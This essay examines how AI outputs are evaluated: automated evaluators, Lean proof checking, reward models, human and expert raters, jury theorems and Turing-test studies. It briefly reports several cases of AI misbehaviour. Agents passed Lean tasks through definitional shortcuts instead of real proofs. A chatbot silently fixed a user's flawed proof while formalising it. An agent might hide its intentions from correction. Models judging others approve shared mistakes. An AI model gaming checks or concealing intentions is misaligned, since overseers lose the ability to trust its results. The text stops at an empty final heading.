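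In *The Era of Experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees that agents which learn mainly from experience could become superhuman, but he thinks rewarding them this way would make them dangerous. He imagines a hundred measurable quantities and a system that learns how much weight to give each. If every possible weighting would give a powerful agent a reason to do something terrible, no way of choosing the weights helps. For example, an agent rewarded for its user's heart rate and step count might earn the most reward by forcing him to exercise for the rest of his life.

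Developers can correct such behaviour when they see it, and Byrnes expects this to work until an agent plans well enough to anticipate the correction and hide its intentions. Rewarding only results within the next hour might make the agent safer, but it would give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. Byrnes thinks a solution probably exists, because human brains also learn from rewards and some people are both capable and kind. But he says nobody knows which innate rewards make them that way.

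His objection doesn't weaken the claim about capability. A heart monitor has no understanding, but its readings can be used to select very effective ways of changing a heart rate. The monitor can't measure whether those ways are good for the person wearing it.

### Programs and events as judges

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, combines trial and selection with language models. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how the system keeps a population of programs, each encoding a possible solution to a problem. Language models propose changes to these programs, and an automatic evaluator scores the results. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that a person has to supply instructions, a first program and the evaluator. The system then runs and ranks the new programs itself. It keeps the best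 of those that work correctly, while preserving some variety so that the search doesn't settle on one kind of solution too early.

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) lists uses of AlphaEvolve, including scheduling work in data centres, simplifying circuits on AI chips and finding faster ways to multiply matrices. An evaluator for matrix multiplication has to check that the product is right and count the steps. It doesn't need to understand why a shortcut works or how anyone might have thought of it.

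AlphaEvolve also avoids much of evolution's waste because its variants are not random. A language model generates them using extensive knowledge of programming, much as Turing's experimenter would think of a change likely to fix a weakness. The intelligence is used to produce candidates, and the judge can stay as simple as before.

Designing the evaluator still takes work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. *The Calibration Turn* adds that complex biology, clinical medicine and social science often have no clear evaluator that is easy to run. Verifier's law would predict slower progress in these fields.

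In forecasting, events can do the scoring. Suppose a forecaster gives an event the probability *q*, and the organisers charge a penalty of (1 − *q*)² if it happens and *q*² if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is 70%, and says so, expects a penalty of

0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

If he claims to be certain of rain, he expects a penalty of 0.30. Honest probabilities give the lowest expected penalty, and over many questions the better informed forecaster will tend to do best. The scorer, like the clerk with the answer key, needs no talent, since he only has to record whether it rained.

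### What a proof checker certifies

A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof without waiting for an outcome in the world. Lean's kernel, the small core program that checks proofs, applies the same rules whether a person or a machine wrote the proof. *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026), on a result in geometry, comes with 1,945,081 lines of Lean. Its authors consider it neither realistic nor meaningful for people to inspect every line. But they accept responsibility for the definitions and the statement of the theorem, because the kernel can't detect when a formal statement fails to express the intended theorem.

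A formal statement can be wrong in ways that are easy to miss. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) mentions definitions that differ from the intended ones, missing assumptions, and conditions that nothing can meet. For example, one can easily prove that every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square, because no such primes exist. One group of AI agents worked on 71 Lean tasks, and 34 of the tasks passed through a shortcut in a definition, without a real proof. Somebody has to compare the formal statement with the intended claim. This is much less work than checking the proof, since the statement and its definitions are usually far shorter.

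OpenAI's 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, shows why it matters to say exactly what the checker has certified. OpenAI proved that solutions can "blow up" in a finite time, and published both a written paper and a Lean version. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. One lemma in the paper controls a function using four more derivatives of its input than of its output. The closest Lean result needs five, which makes it weaker. Elsewhere, the two versions prove different bounds by different arguments. The Lean proof establishes the theorem, but it doesn't certify the paper's argument. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written argument is wrong.

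They show how this can happen with a much simpler theorem, that

*x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 ≥ 0 whenever *x* ≥ −1.

A user gave a chatbot an invalid proof of a true statement and asked for the same argument in Lean, a proof checker. The statement is true because its left side equals (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), but the user's proof factored it as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which gives −1 instead of 1 when *x* is 0. The chatbot used the correct factors in its Lean version, and Lean accepted it. Anyone who took this as a check of the original argument would have been misled.

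Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithfully translating mathematical prose, with all its ambiguities, is in general harder than deciding whether programs halt. This worst-case result rules out a method that always succeeds, but people may still translate the statement of a particular theorem well enough.

Lean also can't assess whether a theorem was worth proving. It accepts a proof of 2 + 2 = 4 just as it accepts a proof of a result about fluids. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) warns that an AI system trained only for formal correctness could produce "odorless" proofs, which look well written but lack what good human authors convey along with the logic. As machines produce more valid proofs, mathematicians will have to spend more of their time understanding them and deciding which ones matter, which Lean can't do for them.

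### Choosing a criterion and applying it

In most of these cases, people had already decided what would count as success. They had devised the rules of chess, written the evaluator or approved the formal statement. A critic can therefore argue that selection still depended on an intelligent judge, who did the work in advance.

William Dembski and Robert Marks put a related argument into mathematical form in *The Search for a Search* (2010). Dembski is a leading advocate of intelligent design, the view that living things show evidence of a designer. Suppose that one of 1,000 boxes contains a prize and a searcher may open only one. If he picks at random, his chance of success *p* is 1/1000. A better search is a rule that makes some boxes more likely than others, and he might look for a rule that succeeds with some higher probability *q*. But if he picks the rule at random too, without favouring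 any box, his chance of getting one that good is at most

*p*/*q*.

At most one rule in 500 can work at least half the time, because the average success rate of all the rules is 1/1000 and would be higher if more of them worked that often. Dembski and Marks conclude that a successful search depends on information that somebody or something supplied beforehand, and that evolution needs such a source too.

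Critics accept the arithmetic but question how it applies to nature. The mathematician Olle Häggström objected that Dembski's earlier arguments of this type treat every possible assignment of fitness to genes as equally likely. In nearly all of those assignments, changing one gene would be as disruptive as replacing the whole genome at random. In nature, though, an organism with a small mutation usually does about as well as its parent. The biologist Joe Felsenstein and the computer scientist Tom English replied to the search-for-a-search argument. They pointed out that organisms that reproduce at different rates already do far better than a random search, and that ordinary physics helps explain why small changes tend to have small effects.

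The theorem measures how much a search favours its target. Regularities in nature can favour a target without any intelligence, so the theorem doesn't show that evolution had an intelligent judge. For AI, though, the critic is right that people usually choose the criterion, and the important question is how much intelligence choosing the criterion takes compared with applying it.

| Process | Who chooses the criterion | What it takes to apply it |
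|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Nobody | Organisms live, reproduce and die |
| Self-play at chess | The people who made the rules | Recognising how a game ended |
| AlphaEvolve | Experts, sometimes over many months | Running a program and measuring the result |
| Formal proof | Mathematicians who approve the statement | Checking each logical step |
| Forecasting | Whoever writes the question | Recording what happened |

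When people choose the criterion, they choose it once or revise it a few times, and a machine or a clerk can then apply it to millions of candidates. The people who choose it do not need to be as intelligent as the candidates it selects. The inventors of chess could not have followed AlphaZero's play, and a mathematician can state a conjecture without knowing how to prove it. The parity claim therefore fails for choosing a criterion as well as for applying one.

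But choosing a good criterion can take a great deal of knowledge. A mistake in the criterion affects every verdict based on it, and a capable candidate may exploit the mistake. The experts who used AlphaEvolve could improve their criteria because they could tell when a solution was invalid. Recognizing a failure is not always enough, however. Zaera, Cliff and Bruten knew that their fish were not schooling but still could not write down what schooling was.

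## The case for feedback from many people

Someone who can't define how fish school can still watch two groups of simulated fish and say which looks more like a school. Training on human feedback relies on choices like this instead of a formula. But people are slow and expensive, and training a large system takes an enormous number of scores. Anyone who relies on human feedback therefore has to explain how so few judgments can be enough before asking whether they are right.

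### How little a verdict carries

Turing pointed out in 1950 that if a teacher can communicate with a pupil only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information that reaches the pupil can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments. He wrote that a child would be very sore by the time he learned to recite the poem "Casabianca" if he had to guess the text and received a blow for every wrong guess.

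The unit of information is the bit, which is what the answer to a yes-or-no question carries when both answers are equally likely. If a rater will choose the first of two outputs with probability *p*, the choice carries on average

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

bits. This equals 1 when *p* is 1/2, and only 0.47 when *p* is 0.9, because a predictable choice tells the learner less. A million choices therefore carry at most a million bits, which is as much as a plain text file of about 20,000 words. Other kinds of feedback carry somewhat more.

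| Feedback on one question | Most information it can carry |
|---|---|
| Choice between two answers | 1 bit |
| Rating from 1 to 7 | 2.8 bits |
| Ranking of nine answers from best to worst | 18.5 bits |
| Checklist of twenty yes-or-no items | 20 bits |

These limits apply however clever the rater is, because a choice between two answers conveys one bit whoever makes it. They also apply to automatic checkers. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* describes a training run on 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each problem and each attempt marked right or wrong, so the whole run supplied at most 320,000 bits.

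Before it receives any feedback, a language model learns to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and this gives it far more information than feedback does. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts the training text of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at about 10^13 tokens, and estimates that the model had room to store about 3 bits for each. The total is about 3 × 10^13 bits, thirty million times as much as a million choices can carry.

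Turing's remedy was to add "unemotional" channels, such as a language in which the teacher can give orders. A pupil who understands orders needs far fewer rewards and punishments. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) applied a similar idea. A person comments on a model's answer, the model writes several revisions, and a scoring function picks the one that best follows the comment. Training then uses the chosen revisions. But a comment helps only if the model can follow it. When the researchers asked models to remove offensive words from a sentence, the largest version of GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time and the smallest 1.0%.

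### From choices to a reward model

Developers mostly chose instead to get more use out of each human choice. People compare pairs of outputs, and a second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The reward model can then score millions of outputs that nobody has looked at.

The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each output a score *r* and assumes that

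P(a rater prefers A to B) = e^*r*(A) / (e^*r*(A) + e^*r*(B)).

Only the difference between the scores matters. Suppose raters prefer answer A to answer B 75% of the time, and B to C 75% of the time. Scores of 2.2, 1.1 and 0 fit these choices, because a difference of 1.1 gives odds of three to one. The difference between A and C is 2.2, so the formula predicts that raters would choose A over C 90% of the time, though nobody has compared the two. In much the same way, chess ratings predict the result of a game between two players who have never met.

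Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The network computes each score from the output's content, so it can also score new outputs. The formula assumes that quality lies on a single scale. If people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices.

### A backflip from 900 choices

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that this works with neural networks on fairly complex tasks. Their raters watched two clips of an agent, each one or two seconds long, and said which was better, that the clips were equally good, or that they couldn't compare them. Most choices took three to five seconds. Meanwhile the agent practised, using the reward model's predictions as its reward, and the raters received new clips of its behaviour.

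The researchers first tried tasks that had a known score, which they hid from the agent. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the real score. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. The agent never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. But in the racing game Enduro, human feedback worked better than the standard method using the game's own score, because raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car.

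They then taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made score. The training took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of the researchers' own time. Across the experiments, people judged less than 1% of what the agents did.

None of the raters could have shown the robot how to move each joint. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for this situation, in which people can recognise the behaviour they want but can't necessarily demonstrate it. That counts against the parity claim, but only for behaviour that is hard to do and easy to recognise, such as a backflip or solving Hernández-Orallo's maze.

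The raters also had to keep giving feedback throughout training. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start, the reward model sometimes learned just part of the goal. One agent playing Pong avoided losing points but didn't score any, and repeated the same rally indefinitely.

### InstructGPT

Five years later, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used the method on GPT-3, a language model that could continue almost any text but often ignored what people asked for. They called the result InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, chosen partly by a screening test, and the work had three steps:

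1. The contractors wrote good answers to many of about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate the answers.
2. They ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings.
3. The model answered another 31,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning made answers that the reward model scored highly more likely. A penalty kept the model from moving too far from where it had started.

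The third step used no human verdicts. The rankings in the second step contained well under a million bits of information, even if every list had nine answers, while the largest model had 175 billion weights.

Raters preferred that model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion weights to those from the full GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only what is in the source text, 21% of the InstructGPT models' answers contained made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's.

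The 85% measures how much raters liked the answers, and the raters came from the same group that had supplied the training data. Ouyang and colleagues therefore recruited contractors who had supplied none of it and found that they preferred InstructGPT about as often, so the model hadn't merely learned the quirks of 40 people. The result doesn't show that raters could have judged a model more capable than themselves, because GPT-3 made mistakes that most adults would notice.

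### Pointing to an ability

Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one book in a library of a million, but not enough to write one. Similarly, the best explanation of why so little feedback achieves so much is that it only has to pick out the good answers from the good and bad ones a language model can already produce. The model has already learned grammar, facts and many styles of writing from its training text.

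Several of the InstructGPT results fit this explanation. Reinforcement learning on the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. Over 96% of the training data was in English, but in examples the researchers selected, the model also followed some instructions in French and answered questions about computer code. They did not measure these abilities. GPT-3 also improved without further training when users put a few examples of good behaviour in the prompt. InstructGPT won 71% of comparisons against this version, down from 85% against GPT-3 without the examples, so prompting alone could bring out some of what feedback did.

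Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tested how small a change to a model can be and still help. They froze a language model with about 7.6 billion weights and added 13 adjustable numbers, 26 bytes in all, each of which shifts many weights together in a fixed pattern. They then tuned only these 13 numbers by reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems, rewarding each correct final answer. Accuracy rose from 76% to 91%. Training the same 13 numbers to imitate worked solutions raised it only to 83%.

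The size of the gain is uncertain, because a table in the same paper lists the untrained model at 88.2% on this test, a figure taken from another group. Training 13 numbers raised the average score on six mathematics tests from 40.3% to 50.1%, while retraining all the weights raised it to 55.2%. Either way, 26 bytes are too few to hold the mathematics needed for these tests, so the model must have had most of the ability beforehand. Morris and colleagues add that this family of models may have seen similar problems in its training text. The experiment shows how little information a model may need, but it doesn't show that human raters supply the right information, because the judge was an automatic checker.

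Imitation probably does worse here because a worked solution doesn't show which of its features matter, so a model that imitates it has to learn the wording along with the reasoning. A reward contains much less information, but all of it concerns success. The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) gives a similar explanation and adds that training on rewards works only for models that are already strong, because a few bits can't teach a language from scratch. As Wei noted, pass-or-fail scores don't help with a problem that a model always fails, so developers often first train the model on text that resembles the task, until it succeeds some of the time.

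On this account, what training can achieve depends heavily on the base model, the model before any feedback. If it has learned from the writing of experts in every field, raters who are experts in none might still bring out expert answers. This is the strongest reply to the parity claim in defense of feedback from ordinary people. But feedback that only points to existing abilities won't by itself take a model far beyond them. AlphaZero learned chess from scratch, but it could play as many games as it needed, and the rules determined each result without a human rater.

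A few bits of feedback can also teach a model the wrong behavior. InstructGPT often hedged when a simple question had a clear answer. Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was partly because they had told raters to reward humility about what one knows, and the reward model had picked this up. Raters who mistake confidence for knowledge could just as easily teach a model to sound confident.

### Can a reward model outdo its raters?

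If a reward model judged better than the people it learned from, their limits would matter less. Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of raters in those four groups 72.4% of the time and the choices of raters in the fifth group 69.6% of the time. Raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The models had therefore learned standards that the raters largely shared, and could predict the choices of raters they hadn't learned from nearly as well as another rater could.

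A reward model is trained to predict raters' choices, but it may judge better than the raters do if their mistakes are random, because fitting thousands of choices averages out individual errors. If most raters make the same mistake, the model will learn it. Most comparisons in the InstructGPT data had only one rater, to save money, so any averaging had to happen across different questions.

A reward model also applies what it learned from easy comparisons to outputs that raters would find hard to judge. It may do this well, but the test on the fifth group can't show that, because it also used raters' choices as the standard.

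### From crowd workers to specialists

Developers have since changed who does the judging. *Intelligence Testing* (Bowman and Schiefer), an interview with two researchers at Anthropic, discusses the problems with Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where anyone can do small tasks for pay. Sam Bowman roughly estimates that a quarter of the workers there try to do the task, a quarter try to cheat, and the rest do something vaguely like the task as fast as they can. Anthropic instead used a firm called Surge, many of whose workers had degrees and skilled jobs. Bowman guesses that they had to be paid over $20 an hour.

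By 2026 the best-paid raters were earning far more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were advertising that rate for attorneys. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor, a company that sells training data, pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, or about $130 each. According to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, simple tasks pay $12 to $25 an hour, while licensed professionals in medicine, law and finance earn $75 to $200. Mercor's chief executive, who has an interest in reporting high demand, says that demand for experts is three to four times what the company can supply.

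Elon Musk's company xAI also moved towards specialists, though less steadily. Perfil's *xAI frena la contratación de especialistas para entrenar a Grok* reports that the company dismissed several of its AI tutors, many of them generalists, and then looked for accountants, scientists and comedians to train its chatbot. It later paused this hiring, at least partly because its personnel department couldn't keep up.

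Those who pay specialists to judge a model accept Plato's claim that a judge of medicine has to know medicine, but they needn't accept that the judge must be as capable as the model. Gold (2026), in *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, interviewed Alice Chiao, a physician who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford and now grades medical answers through Mercor. Chiao said the model sometimes gives answers she wouldn't have thought of. At other times she finds something misleading, alarmist or unsafe and corrects it. She can evidently assess answers she could not have produced unaided, though her approval doesn't prove they are right.

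Specialists also have to find questions that a model still gets wrong, and this may become difficult sooner than judging does. Dagens PS reports that Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who works for Surge, describes writing problems he is convinced no model will solve for two years, then giving them to the latest version of ChatGPT and seeing an answer half an hour later.

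### Written standards and model judges

Many experts now write rubrics, detailed lists of what a good answer must contain. The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed dozens of them for The Verge, and his article appears in Chinese as 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). He writes that chatbots trained on people's ratings had become good at sounding intelligent but were still too unreliable for much real work. Software was an exception, because a computer can check whether code runs. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to create one.

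A worker the article calls Katya joined several hundred others on such a project. They made up questions a user might ask, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what made it ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed it.

A rubric with twenty yes-or-no items can provide up to twenty bits of feedback on each answer, and a judge can reuse it for any number of answers to the same question. Rubrics can also reduce the skill needed to judge, though experts still have to choose the criteria. A physician has to write an item such as "warns against taking these two drugs together", but a careful reader can check it. An item such as "explains the risks well" still takes judgement to check.

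Ahmad Al-Dahle, Airbnb's chief technology officer, writes in a VentureBeat opinion piece that a rubric, like a set of tests, misses whatever its author didn't think of, and that experts often sense something is wrong before they can say what. He also fears there will be fewer such experts, because companies now give AI the junior work in which people used to develop that sense. He says that major technology companies hire half as many new graduates as in 2019. This doesn't yet show a shortage of good judges, but one would take years to appear.

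Models increasingly do the judging, either by applying a written standard or by serving as reward models. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a cycle in which people label outputs, a reward model learns from the labels and guides the training, and people then label new outputs to improve the reward model. Bowman said that Anthropic was early to give models any quick text task that didn't need perfect reliability, including some evaluation. People kept the tasks where they were likely to give better input than a model.

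Dividing the work this way means accepting that an ordinary rater is no longer the best available judge of everything. Human standards still matter, because the model judges learn from human choices or follow criteria that people wrote.

### Verdicts from users

The people who use chatbots far outnumber the people paid to train them. If a hundred million users each chose between two answers once a week, each week they would supply up to a hundred million bits, over a hundred times as many as the InstructGPT rankings contained. Many chatbots have buttons for approving or rejecting an answer, and each click gives one bit.

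Users already provide much of the material that paid raters judge. Most of the prompts for InstructGPT came from customers of OpenAI, which had told them it might use their data for training. On a later project, Katya graded conversations between a chatbot and real people, many of whom seemed to be practising English in Malaysia and Vietnam. She judged how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was suitable.

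Users have an advantage over any hired expert because they know what they wanted. Ouyang and colleagues note that their raters had to infer this from the prompt and may sometimes have got it wrong. Users may also find out later whether the advice worked, like the person who eats the cake in Silver and Sutton's example. We can rely on such verdicts without accepting the parity claim.

But users who ask because they don't know the answer, as in Huyen's mathematical example, can judge only whether a reply is clear, pleasant and plausible. They usually rate it before seeing any results. We can learn a great deal about what people like from a hundred million such ratings, but how much we can learn about which answers are correct depends on whether the users who are wrong tend to be wrong in the same way.

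## Whether the errors of many human judges cancel

Suppose a thousand users choose between two answers, one of them correct, and only a hundred users know which. If the other nine hundred choose at random, they split about evenly and the hundred decide the vote. If most of the nine hundred share a mistaken idea, they outvote the hundred. Having many judges can therefore make up for what individual judges don't know only to the extent that their errors are random.

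### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet worked out the favourable case in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* gives his assumptions: one of two answers is correct, every voter has the same probability *p* of choosing it, *p* is more than 1/2, and voters make mistakes independently of one another. Condorcet's theorem is that, under these assumptions, the majority becomes more reliable as an odd-sized group grows, and its chance of being right approaches certainty.

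With three judges, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are. If each is right 60% of the time, the chance is

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648.

The same calculation for larger groups gives these results.

| Number of judges | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 50% of the time | Each right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 50% | 35% |
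| 11 | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 50% | 2% |

If 101 judges are each right 60% of the time, about 61 will usually choose the correct answer, and the majority will be wrong only about once in fifty votes. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote is less accurate than a single judge.

The theorem doesn't depend on how intelligent the candidate is. If its assumptions held for human raters, a crowd of people who could barely tell a good answer from a bad one would judge almost perfectly. The parity claim would then fail for crowds even if it were true of every member.

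### Errors with a common cause

Judges can make the same mistakes without speaking to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but they may still have seen the same misleading evidence, learned the same concepts or sat in the same hot room. When one is wrong, the others are more likely to be wrong too.

Suppose we change the example so that 80% of the questions are fair and 20% are misleading. Each judge has a 70% chance of getting a fair question right, but only a 20% chance with a misleading one. On average a judge is still right 60% of the time, since 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6. But a majority of 101 judges will be right about nearly every fair question and wrong about nearly every misleading one, so it will be right about 80% of the time instead of 98%, and adding more judges won't improve that.

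Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a jury theorem with more defensible assumptions than Condorcet's. It implies that large groups do better than small ones but remain fallible, which fits this example.

Something similar happens when judges give ratings and someone takes the average. Let each judge's error have variance σ², a measure of how widely it spreads, and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two judges. The sum of *n* errors contains *n* variances, each equal to σ², and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

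[*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ²] / *n*² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

As *n* grows, the term with (1 − ρ)/*n* approaches zero and σ²ρ remains. If ρ is 0.2, five judges bring the variance down to 0.36σ² and 101 judges to 0.208σ², but no number of judges brings it below 0.2σ². Five judges with independent errors would reach 0.2σ². In the example with misleading questions, the correlation between two judges is 1/6, which many people would consider low.

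Real panels lie between the extremes. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of GPT-4 in Annotating Emotion Appraisal Ratings* (2025) analyses a task in which people read about an event and guessed, on five-point scales, how the person who lived through it had seen it. Taking the majority vote of five readers cut the typical error from 1.57 points to 0.99. If the readers' errors had been independent, averaging five ratings would have cut it to about 0.70. If we treat the majority vote as an average, which is only roughly right, the formula implies that the readers' errors have a correlation of about 0.25, and that adding more readers could never bring the panel's error below about 0.78.

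A majority vote can also be less accurate than one good judge. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 language models on multiple-choice questions. The majority was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The voters were models answering questions rather than people judging answers, but the arithmetic of voting is the same.

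### When most judges do not know

Suppose a tenth of all judges know the right answer, like the hundred informed users in the opening example, and the rest toss a coin. A random vote is then right 55% of the time, and the majority of 1,001 judges is right 99.9% of the time. If the uninformed judges instead lean towards the wrong answer and choose correctly only 40% of the time, a random vote is right 46% of the time, and the majority of 1,001 is right less than 1% of the time. Mahran's point that a majority vote loses a distinction only one member can draw therefore depends on how the others vote.

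Adding judges cannot help if none of them can tell a valid argument from a flawed one, because there is no informed minority to decide the vote when the others' errors cancel. If they all guess, the majority is as likely to be wrong as right, however many vote. Adding judges also doesn't remove the effect of something irrelevant that sways them, and the result only reflects that influence more precisely.

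Raters who can't check an answer have to judge it by other signs, the obvious ones being its length, how confident it sounds and whether it agrees with what they already think. All of these can produce shared errors. Every rater can see which answer is longer, and people who hold the same misconception will mark down the same correct answer for contradicting it. To find out how often this happens, researchers need tasks whose correct answers are known to them but not to the judges.

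### Turing tests

In a Turing test, the organisers know whether a person or a machine wrote each text, so they can count the judges' mistakes. But telling whether a machine wrote a text is not the same as telling whether the text is good.

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had interrogators exchange messages with a person and an AI system at the same time and then say which was the person. The first interrogators were psychology undergraduates at one university and paid online workers, who had five minutes. Jones and Bergen released those results in 2025. Later they gave other online workers fifteen minutes. They told the language models to act like an introverted young person who uses slang. For comparison, they also tested ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. The table gives the share of games in which interrogators correctly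 picked the human.

| AI system | Students, 5 minutes | Online workers, 5 minutes | Online workers, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA | 82% | 73% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 | 55% | 35% | 44% |
| GPT-4.5 | 31% | 24% | Not tested |
| GPT-5 | Not tested | Not tested | 41% |

The interrogators would have been right half the time if they had guessed at random. Against GPT-4.5 they did much worse, so their idea of how a person writes fitted the model better than it fitted the people. A majority vote would have made the error worse. If 101 online workers had independently judged the same pair, each with a 24% chance of being right, the majority would almost certainly have mistaken the machine for the human.

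The students did better against every system. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students could draw on knowledge shared at their university, such as the latest slang or where to have lunch on campus. The workers who had fifteen minutes did somewhat better than those who had five, but the two groups were made up of different people, and the improvement against Llama could be chance. Within the longer games, the number of messages did not affect accuracy. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), which asked people to tell a real group discussion from a generated one, also found no significant effect of length.

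Interrogators mostly made small talk or asked about feelings and opinions. They were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its instructions, but few tried either. Those few may have been better interrogators to begin with. If the tactics themselves work, though, people could learn them quickly, much as Kruger and Dunning's students learned to check logic problems from a short packet.

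A smaller Finnish experiment shows a shared error. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected Finns to catch ChatGPT 5.2 easily, because spoken Finnish differs a lot from written Finnish and models have seen less of it. After playing for 30 to 100 minutes, 17 of their 36 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The judges explained their current guess after each question, and in 23 of these explanations, 16 judges cited colloquial language as a sign of a human. Of those 23 guesses, 2 were right, 15 were wrong and 6 were undecided. The model had usually written the more colloquial answer. Judges who asked how an AI system works, or who looked for memories and personal tastes, did better than chance, which suggests that the answers differed in ways a person could notice.

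Most of these judges did not confer, but they shared an outdated belief about what machines can't do, so a larger panel would have repeated the mistake.

In other cases a larger panel might well help. *RogueAI* (2026) describes a game in which Italian players questioned two AI systems, one of which had instructions to deceive them. Over 415 sessions, the players identified the deceiver 56.6% of the time. If their errors were independent, a majority vote of 101 players would be right about 91% of the time. But the deceiver's answers were consistently shorter, more hedged and less helpful, and players didn't use these differences. Whether a majority vote would improve accuracy depends on which cues they used instead.

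### As the judged systems improve

If the human ceiling argument is right, judges will do worse as candidates improve. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, tested this with 3,824 people and two generations of OpenAI's models. Each participant read a short story, for example about a lie or a misunderstanding, followed by two correct answers to a question about it, one by a person and one by a model. Some had to pick the model's answer and others the person's. The researchers also gave the models the same task. They measured sensitivity, which is 0 for guessing, higher for better judges, and negative for judges who are wrong more often than right.

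| Judge | Answers from | Picking the model's answer | Picking the person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | People and GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| People | People and GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4 | People and GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 |
| GPT-5 | People and GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 |

People got worse at telling the answers apart, either because the answers had become too similar for anyone to distinguish or because people missed the differences that remained. To check, Zhao and colleagues gave a simple statistical model twelve features of each answer, such as its length, punctuation and typing errors. The model identified the source correctly 98.3% of the time for GPT-4 and 92.5% for GPT-5. Most of the difference therefore remained, and GPT-5 could detect it.

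GPT-4's answers were longer than human ones, and people correctly took length as a sign of a machine. GPT-5's answers were not longer than human ones, but people still went by length and made little use of punctuation or typing errors, so they shared the same error. People who often used chatbots were better at picking out GPT-5's answer, so some had apparently updated how they judged.

Not every experiment shows a decline. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people identified AI systems with 64% to 74% accuracy, depending on the model, and did best against the largest one. But the experiment was small, and a model's size is only a rough guide to how well it writes.

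Model judges have a related weakness. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that most of them could tell which models were more capable but accepted too many wrong answers. One large judge, Qwen2.5-72B, was good at rejecting weak models' wrong answers but was more lenient with stronger models. The paper attributes this to the stronger models being more similar to the judge, since a judge will approve mistakes that it also makes.

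People's standards can also move together. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examined votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the models on the site improved a great deal, and voters became more likely to reject both answers as bad, even when neither model had changed. Averaging over more voters can't remove a shift that affects them all, so approval rates from different years are hard to compare. Asking voters to choose between two answers on the same day is safer, because they judge both by the same standard.

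### Five experienced readers

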